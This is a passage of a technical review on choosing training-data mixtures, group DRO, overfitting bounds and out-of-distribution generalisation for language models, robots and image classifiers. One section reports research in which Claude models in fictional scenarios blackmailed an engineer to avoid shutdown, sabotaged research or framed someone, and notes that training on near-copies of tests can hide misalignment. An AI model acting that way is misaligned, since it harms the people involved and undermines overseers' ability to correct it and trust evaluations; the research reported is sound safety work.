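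Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, point out two problems with using group DRO with GRPO. The GRPO loss can be zero both for a task the model always fails and for one it has mastered, so it is a poor guide to which task needs more weight. A task with many uninformative prompts also has less influence on training than its weight implies.

Their method therefore bases the weights on rewards. Using the lowest reward alone put nearly all the weight on one task at a time, so they give each task a score,

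recent improvement + λ · average reward,

and raise the weights of the tasks with low scores. A larger λ puts more emphasis on the worst task. A special sampler then discards uninformative prompts and draws replacements until the useful prompts match the weights. If 80% of a task's prompts have been uninformative, the sampler draws about five times as many from the start, up to a cap.

They tested each part separately on a model with 3 billion parameters, using three tasks: arithmetic puzzles, logic puzzles and ARC, in which the model infers a rule from examples. DAPO is an existing method that also replaces uninformative prompts but doesn't control which tasks the replacements come from. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

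| Method | Worst task | Average |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.3 | 52.0 |
| GRPO with adaptive weights | 41.9 | 43.9 |
| DAPO | 52.6 | 65.2 |
| GRPO with the special sampler and equal weights | 54.6 | 68.9 |

Combining the adaptive weights with the sampler raised worst-task accuracy to 58.8%, 28.5 points above GRPO. The sampler with fixed equal weights achieved 24.3 points of that gain. Adaptive weights did much less on their own, partly because they didn't fully take effect. ARC received an average weight of about 0.80 but supplied only about 45% of the useful prompts.

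With nine tasks, the full method reached 46.3% on the worst one, 16 points above GRPO and 6 above DAPO. Raising λ improved the result on the worst task but lowered the average. On a mixture of mathematics, ARC and science questions, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 37.6% accuracy on its worst task, compared with 25.0% for DAPO and 15.0% for GRPO.

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* groups prompts by difficulty instead of by task. It tracks how often the model finds at least one correct answer in eight attempts, and moves prompts between groups as the model improves. One version gives more weight to groups with a high average loss. For models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, this version raised the share of benchmark problems solved in at least one of eight attempts by 4.9, 7.4 and 5.6 percentage points over GRPO. In a separate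 test on competition mathematics, accuracy on the worst group rose from 33.9% to 39.6%.

It is unclear how well this version identifies hard prompts, because it uses the GRPO loss. The advantages for each prompt add up to zero, so the main part of that loss is close to zero before each model update for both easy and hard prompts.

Another version leaves the weights equal and changes how many answers the model generates for prompts in each group, keeping the average at four. In theory, the best number is proportional to the square root of the variance in a group's gradients. Neyman derived this rule for survey sampling, and it reduces the overall noise, not the worst-case loss. This version improved the eight-attempt results by 5.4, 6.0 and 5.7 points, so training may get much of the benefit without targeting the worst case.

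### Can later training repair a poor mixture?

Choosing a good mixture matters less if later training can make up for a bad one. Xu and Zheng (2026), in *Everything in Moderation*, study whether it can for *mid-training*, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 30 mixtures of five kinds of reasoning problem, with five runs per mixture. They fitted a curve to 24 of the mixtures and used the other six to check it.

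Every domain did best with a moderate share of the data, with fitted peaks at 9.9% for ciphers, 15.0% for logic, 15.9% for invented mathematical operations, 26.0% for counterfactual reasoning and 35.1% for puzzles. These shares add up to 101.9%, so no mixture can give every domain its best share. Each peak also depends on how the other four shares change, because one share can't rise unless another falls. Xu and Zheng therefore don't claim to have found a mixture that is best for all five.

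The peaks suggest that worst-case weighting has a limit. Puzzles were by far the hardest domain, with 12.5% accuracy after training on equal shares. A rule that kept moving data to the domain with the lowest accuracy would push the puzzle share past 35%, where even puzzle accuracy starts to fall.

Xu and Zheng then fine-tuned the 24 models with extra data for neglected domains. Accuracy rose in 116 of 120 cases, by 4.3 points on average, but none of the 240 gaps between pairs of domains shrank by 5 points or more. Fine-tuning on equal shares gave almost the same result. This is weak evidence that the effects of a mixture are permanent, since many of the gaps come from the domains themselves. Before any of this training, the model scored 83.6% on counterfactual reasoning and 3.6% on puzzles. The rule for allocating the extra data also meant that a gap could shrink by at most about 7 points.

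Their comparison of complete training pipelines suggests the opposite conclusion. The table gives average accuracy in per cent after each stage.

| Mid-training mixture | Mid-training | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mid-training | 40.3 | 64.1 | 65.3 |
| 72% ciphers, two domains left out | 36.6 | 64.8 | 65.9 |
| Equal shares | 56.3 | 64.8 | 66.1 |
| Chosen using the fitted curves | 58.2 | 67.3 | 69.6 |

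Ordinary fine-tuning removed a 20-point difference between the lopsided mixture and equal shares. Accuracy on one of the omitted domains, invented operations, rose from 33.2% to 94.0%, higher than the 86.0% reached with equal shares. The mixture in the last row kept a small lead, but that lead isn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

### Robots that learn by imitation

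Robot datasets differ more than text sources do, because each may come from a different robot with its own cameras and controls. In *imitation learning*, a model learns to predict the action that a human demonstrator took. Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Mix*, use DoReMi's procedure to choose weights for such data, but they had to make three changes:

- They rescale the actions in each domain to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, because otherwise a domain with larger movements has a larger loss. In one test, half of the choice was a domain of random actions that no model could predict. With a simpler rescaling, it got 94% of the weight, but with this one it got 16%.
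- They divide each dimension of an action into bins and predict the bin. Squared error on the raw values can be very high for a few unusual actions, making a domain look as if it has more room for improvement than it does.
- They stop training the reference model before it overfits any domain. If it memorises a small dataset, its loss there is close to zero, and the excess loss becomes the raw loss again. Using a reference model from 50,000 steps later lowered the final success rate by over 15% on average.

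The main test used 11 datasets with about 350,000 demonstrations. Across four tasks on two real robots, with ten attempts at each, the new weights beat weighting by size by 38% on average and weights chosen by experts by 32%. The method raised the share of one dataset, Toto, from 3.4% to 16.3%, probably because its actions have an unusual distribution. Hejna and colleagues say giving such datasets more weight isn't necessarily desirable. Part of the improvement may be luck, because Toto happens to contain pouring motions similar to one of the test tasks, flipping a bowl.

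On Bridge, a dataset from a single type of robot, the weights made no notable difference when all the data was available. They helped when the team kept only 25% of the data, because the weights then determined which demonstrations remained.

*ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026), a follow-up, reduces the compute needed for the search by using reference and proxy models with only 15 million trainable parameters. It also adds a term that rewards spreading the weight across domains. For fixed excess losses g_i, the best weights are then proportional to exp(g_i/λ). With the paper's setting of λ = 0.1, a domain whose excess loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times as much weight. Without the term, the domain with the highest excess loss would get all the weight. The table shows success rates in per cent over seven domains, for final models with 50 million parameters.

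| Weights | Average | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 68.4 | 51.4 |
| Re-Mix | 74.8 | 65.4 |
| ProMix | 76.2 | 68.5 |
| ProMix with raw loss | 72.4 | 54.2 |
| ProMix without the spreading term | 73.8 | 48.7 |

With raw loss, the worst domain did only slightly better than with equal weights, and without the spreading term it did worse. The full method's average did not differ significantly from Re-Mix's. Its search took 11 GPU-hours regardless of the final model's size, while Sima and colleagues put a full-size Re-Mix search at 16 GPU-hours for a 50-million-parameter model and 192 for a 7-billion-parameter one. The mixture weights from the small proxy also beat equal weights on a 7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture.

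## Can the mixture overfit to the chosen test distributions?

The mixture can overfit in two ways. A developer compares mixtures on a limited sample from each test distribution, so the winning mixture may score best because of quirks in those samples. The chosen distributions may also leave out something that comes up after deployment. More data from the same distributions helps only with the first problem. The second is usually more serious, because a mixture has so few numbers to adjust that it has limited room to fit quirks in the samples.

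### Overfitting the samples

Suppose a developer trains a model on each of N candidate mixtures and measures its average loss on n fresh examples from each of m test distributions. If losses lie between 0 and 1, as error rates do, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that any one average is off by more than t to 2·exp(−2nt²). Adding up this chance over all N·m averages shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every average is within

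t = √( log(2Nm/δ) / (2n) )

of the true risk. The mixture with the lowest measured worst-case loss then has a true worst-case risk at most 2t above the best candidate's. At worst, its own measured loss is too low by t and the best candidate's is too high by t.

The number of candidates appears only inside a logarithm, so a long search adds little overfitting. The table gives t for six test distributions and δ = 0.05.

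| Search | Examples per test distribution | t |
|---|---|---|
| One mixture, fixed in advance | 1,000 | 0.052 |
| All 8,008 mixtures of seven sources in steps of 10% | 1,000 | 0.085 |
| All mixtures of 50 sources in steps of 2% | 1,000 | 0.189 |
| All 8,008 mixtures of seven sources | 100 | 0.269 |
| 100 mixtures, fixed in advance | 1,000 | 0.071 |
| 100 mixtures, each chosen after seeing whether the last one did better | 1,000 | 0.193 |

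With 50 sources there are about 5 × 10²⁸ mixtures, a number large enough to matter even after taking its logarithm. Small samples matter more, because t shrinks only with the square root of n.

The last row shows the cost of repeated tuning. The developer trains only 100 models, but each yes-or-no result changes what comes next, so the plan could have led to any of about 2¹⁰⁰ mixtures. The guarantee has to hold for all of them. (It also covers only the mixtures on the grid. Extending it to those in between requires the loss to change smoothly with the weights, which fails when a model jumps from one minimum to another.)

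These are upper limits, and the actual errors are usually smaller. But a worst-case objective also introduces a bias, because the highest measured error rate tends to be too high by chance. If a model has a true error rate of 30% on each of 20 test distributions and the developer has 100 examples of each, the highest measured error rate will average about 39%. A worst-case rule would then move weight towards a domain that is no harder than the others. With 10,000 examples of each, the highest would average about 31%.

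Some methods have no list of candidates because they adjust the weights by gradient steps while the model trains. Ding, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *On Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Optimization Problem*, analyse such methods through *stability*, which measures how much the result changes if someone replaces one validation example. If one example has little influence, the result can't depend much on the quirks of the sample. For non-convex losses and step sizes that shrink in proportion to 1/k at step k, they bound the expected gap between the true and measured validation loss by a quantity of order

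K^a / n,

where K is the number of weight updates, n is now the total number of validation examples, and a is between 0 and 1. With a = 1/2, doubling the validation set halves the bound, and taking four times as many steps doubles it. If the model takes many steps between weight updates, a moves closer to 1.

In a test on recognising handwritten characters from one example each, Ding and colleagues found that overfitting increased with the number of outer updates, while the number of model steps between updates had little effect. Stopping the weight search early is therefore a reasonable precaution. However, the theorem is about the average loss over validation examples and doesn't directly cover the maximum loss over several domains.

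### Inside the convex hull

Now suppose the developer has unlimited data from every test distribution. If deployment brings a blend of them, Q = Σ_j λ_j Q_j with non-negative λ_j that sum to 1, then

R(θ, Q) = Σ_j λ_j R(θ, Q_j) ≤ max_j R(θ, Q_j).

This is the guarantee for the convex hull described earlier, and it doesn't require a convex loss or a particular kind of model.

Adding a new benchmark does not strengthen this guarantee if the benchmark only mixes material from the old ones. The worst case over the convex hull of the old benchmarks, which contains all their mixtures, is always one of the old benchmarks (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021, *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*).

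### Outside the convex hull

Suppose one test distribution always has input 0 with label 0, and another always has input 1 with label 1. The models f(x) = x and f(x) = x² both have zero risk on every mixture of the two distributions. At x = 2 they predict 2 and 4 respectively, and no amount of data from these mixtures can be used to choose between them.

The Wasserstein bound described earlier limits the error at x = 2, but using it requires knowing how steep the true function can be. If the true function is x² and the model is x, their maximum slopes between 0 and 2 are 4 and 1. The nearest training input is 1 away, so the bound is (4 + 1) × 1 = 5, while the actual error is 2.

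*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) discusses the same problem in neural networks and calls it *underspecification*. Two networks can perform equally well on the training distribution but compute their answers differently, and so behave differently on other distributions. The paper concludes that standard testing can't give enough assurance that widely deployed general systems are safe. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report a case of this kind. They first trained language models on documents discussing different written specifications of a desired behaviour, then gave them identical fine-tuning on that behaviour. The models could still generalise to different values.

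Worst-case training can also choose the wrong model when a better one is available. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero et al., 2020) uses Colored MNIST, a dataset of red and green handwritten digits in which the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9. Colour predicts the class with 80% accuracy in one training domain and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test domain. Shape allows at most 75% accuracy in all three. The table gives the error rates of two idealised classifiers.

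| Classifier | First training domain | Second training domain | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only colour | 20% | 10% | 90% |
| Uses only shape | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Group DRO on the training domains selects colour, because colour's worst error is 20% instead of 25%. The guarantee for the hull still holds, but it covers every domain where colour is between 80% and 90% accurate, and the test domain is outside that range. When Krueger and colleagues trained real networks, test accuracy was 22.3% with group DRO and 17.1% with ERM, compared with 50% for guessing.

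The Wasserstein bound doesn't apply here, since it assumes a single true labelling function. A different distance does work. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If losses lie between 0 and 1, and d is the distance from Q to the nearest point of the hull, then

R(θ, Q) ≤ max_j R(θ, Q_j) + d.

Here d is 0.7, the difference between 80% and 10%. For the colour classifier the bound is 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9, which is exactly its test error. For the shape classifier the bound is 0.95, far above its test error of 0.25. Because the bound adds the same d for every model, a developer can use it to tell when the guarantee is weakening, but not to choose between models.

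### Tests on unseen image domains

Experiments that hide a whole domain during training can show how often this matters in practice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) ran the best-known early comparison in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They used seven image datasets, each with several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They hid each domain in turn, trained on the rest of the dataset, and tested on the hidden domain. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

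They also compared three ways of choosing each method's settings. The table gives average percentage accuracy on the hidden domains. CORAL is designed to give the network's internal features the same mean and covariance in every domain.

| Method | Settings chosen on unused examples from the training domains | Settings chosen by leaving out one training domain at a time | Settings chosen on the hidden domain |
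|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |

Group DRO did slightly worse than ordinary training (ERM) under all three rules. In the first column, about three-quarters of the deficit comes from the DomainNet dataset, where Group DRO scored 33.7% and ERM scored 41.2%. None of the nine methods beat ERM by more than one percentage point on average.

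A later table in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) has the same pattern, with group DRO at 60.9% and ERM at 63.3% over five of the datasets. That paper also explains why the comparison isn't quite fair to worst-case methods. These datasets have only four to six domains each, too few to measure how badly a method does on its worst unseen domains, so the comparisons use averages. A method could score slightly lower on average and still avoid the worst failures, but these results don't show whether group DRO does.

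The choice of groups may be part of the problem. *Automated Domain Discovery from Multiple Sources to Improve Zero-Shot Generalization* (2021) also found that group DRO often did worse than ERM on unseen domains. A version that regrouped the images, so that images from one source could end up in different groups, beat both. The original groups were based on where the images came from, and new domains may not differ in the same way.

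### Benchmarks left out of the tuning

These image experiments are several years old and test training methods rather than optimised mixtures. The capacity-aware study by Li, Gu and Zhang is more relevant. They tuned the mixture for seven benchmarks, then tested the large model on seven others. Their mixture had the highest average accuracy on the new benchmarks too, ahead of the hand-designed mixture and three other optimised ones, but they describe its results on individual benchmarks only as competitive.

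This is good evidence that the tuning didn't merely fit quirks of the seven chosen tests. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks, because most of the new benchmarks closely resemble one of the old ones. For example, the tuning set included ARC-Challenge and the new set included ARC-Easy, and both sets had tests of Python programming, school mathematics and Chinese-language knowledge.

In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) trained models on the web documents most similar to benchmark questions. Targeting only ten standard benchmarks gave the best results on those ten and matched a strong existing filter with about half the computation, but it weakened broader capabilities. Targeting 39 other benchmarks still matched or beat the existing filters on the original ten.

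Both results support choosing a broad family over a narrow one. A developer who weights 39 varied tasks gives up a little performance on each, but is less likely to find that the next task is very different from all of them.

### Training on cases like the test

Safety training is a clearer example, because the developer cares about behaviour in situations nobody has listed. In fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude language models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research, or framed someone for a crime. To address this, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, generated thousands of similar scenarios and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that avoided the bad action. They compared this with training on a much less similar dataset, in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice.

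| Fine-tuning data | Size in tokens | Bad actions in the test scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | About 29 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The models in the last two rows look equally good on the test scenarios, but they differed on a separate automated audit covering a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on the similar scenarios didn't reduce misalignment on the audit, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Kutasov and colleagues saw the same pattern in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like the test, had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus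 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios.

In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude and stories about AI systems behaving well lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

The content of the answers mattered at least as much as the training data's distance from the test, so these results don't show that training data should simply be as different from the test as possible. In a final step, Claude rewrote each response in the advice dataset to fit the principles better, and without that step the rate of bad actions was 19%. The experiments also compared datasets, not mixture weights, and mostly used mid-sized and small models.

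For someone choosing a mixture by low scores on the test scenarios, the only reason to prefer the advice data to 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test would have been its size. Once near-copies are in the training data, a low score is weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

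### Holding out whole distributions

A developer can detect overfitting to the test samples by using new examples from the same distributions. Detecting whether the chosen distributions omit a relevant one requires data from distributions that had no part in choosing the mixture, so the developer should set aside entire benchmarks, hospitals or languages.

When a developer uses held-out domains to estimate how a model will do on new ones, the sample size is the number of domains, which is usually small. If the model passes on five held-out domains, and future domains come from the same population, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that it will fail on fewer than 45% of future domains. Testing more examples from the same five domains wouldn't lower that bound. Lowering it to 5% would take 59 domains without a failure.

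When domains are scarce, holding some out for tuning can also leave too few to train on. In the 2020 image comparison, choosing settings by leaving out one training domain at a time worked worse than using ordinary held-out examples. For ERM, about four-fifths of the drop came from Colored MNIST, which has only three domains, so holding out one for testing and another for tuning leaves one to train on. This is a reason to collect more domains before tuning this way, but little reason to avoid using held-out domains for a final check.

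A team can also overfit to a held-out distribution if it keeps revising the mixture until the held-out score improves, because it is then in effect optimising for that distribution too. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used the hidden domain for tuning, they limited each method to 20 evaluations on it and reported those results separately. They also suggest adding random noise to each score before the developer sees it, a technique from differential privacy that lets developers reuse a validation set more times before they overfit to it.

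### Extrapolating beyond the family

Krueger and colleagues try to widen the hull without new data. Their method lets the weights in the worst case go below zero, down to −a, as long as they still sum to 1. With k domains, the objective becomes

(1 + ka) · max_i R_i(θ) − a · Σ_i R_i(θ).

On Colored MNIST, the colour classifier scores 0.2 + 0.1a and the shape classifier scores 0.25 for any a, so the shape classifier has the lower, and better, score when a is above 0.5. The test domain corresponds to weights of 8 and −7 on the two training domains. Setting a = 7 gives the colour classifier a score of 0.9, which is its actual test error.

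They found a simpler version easier to train. It minimises the total risk plus a penalty on the variance of the risks across domains. It reached 68.7% accuracy on the test domain, compared with 22.3% for group DRO, but they took the settings from earlier work that had tuned them on the test domain. When settings were chosen without access to the hidden domain, the method's accuracy was within one percentage point of ERM's on each of four datasets from the 2020 comparison.

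Extrapolation works on Colored MNIST because the test domain differs from the training domains in the same way they differ from each other, but by much more. If all the training images were sharp and the test images blurred, no value of *a* would help. Like group DRO, the method also has trouble with noisy domains, and Krueger and colleagues report poor results when noise levels differ.

The theory is not encouraging either. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that allowing negative weights can produce negative probabilities, so some of the "distributions" in the widened set couldn't occur. They also prove that, in a game where new combinations arrive one after another, doing well on all the extrapolated combinations is NP-hard, although it doesn't require many more observations than doing well on ordinary blends.

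### Penalising extreme weights

A penalty for moving far from equal weights, or from a trusted starting mixture, makes the search less sensitive to noise. In the earlier example of 20 equally hard test distributions, the domain with the unluckiest sample has a measured error rate about 0.086 too high. Without a penalty, a worst-case rule gives that domain all the weight. With the spreading term from ProMix and λ = 0.1, it gets about 2.4 times as much as an average domain. Poolside's penalty for moving away from its hand-designed mixture has a similar purpose.

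Keeping some generic text in the mixture also helps. Sedova and colleagues describe it as an implicit regulariser because it lets a model repeat a small target dataset more often before overfitting. But neither a penalty nor generic text can supply a kind of data missing from every source. A strong penalty also makes the mixture respond more slowly to domains that really are harder.

### Adding distributions where the model fails

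The most direct remedy is to look for failures and add the distributions that caused them, as in the last of Słowik and Bottou's five steps. Each added distribution enlarges the hull if it isn't already a mixture of the others. The repeated game of Rosenfeld and colleagues is a rough model of this, since the learner sees a new distribution in each round and can then retrain. For strongly convex losses, they prove that ERM on everything seen so far, or a version with added noise, has the best possible regret guarantee without further assumptions about the distributions. This is a reason to look for new distributions before trying to improve the weights.

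The added data should represent a kind of situation, not just the particular failure. Kutasov and colleagues traced Claude's misbehaviour when using software tools partly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. They added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to those chats. Although the model never needed the tools, its behaviour in the test scenarios improved faster than with the original chats. They kept the test scenarios out of this training, so the scenarios were still a valid test.

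Finding failures by hand tends to miss situations that people don't think of. The *Learning Theory* agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) poses a possible alternative as an open problem. It asks whether a model contains enough information to construct the contexts in which it would itself behave badly, and calls this problem *eliciting bad contexts*. A solution could, in theory, generate training data close enough to deployment to remove most of the shift between them. Nobody has a general method yet, and the agenda asks for even a simple artificial setting in which the model can do this in a non-trivial way.

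Developers can also keep training on data from deployment, so that the family of distributions changes as deployment conditions do. AISI points out that the guarantees for such online training apply to average performance, so individual errors can still occur. With an error rate of one in 100,000, a system that makes a million decisions will get about ten wrong, which may be too many if any one could cause serious harm.
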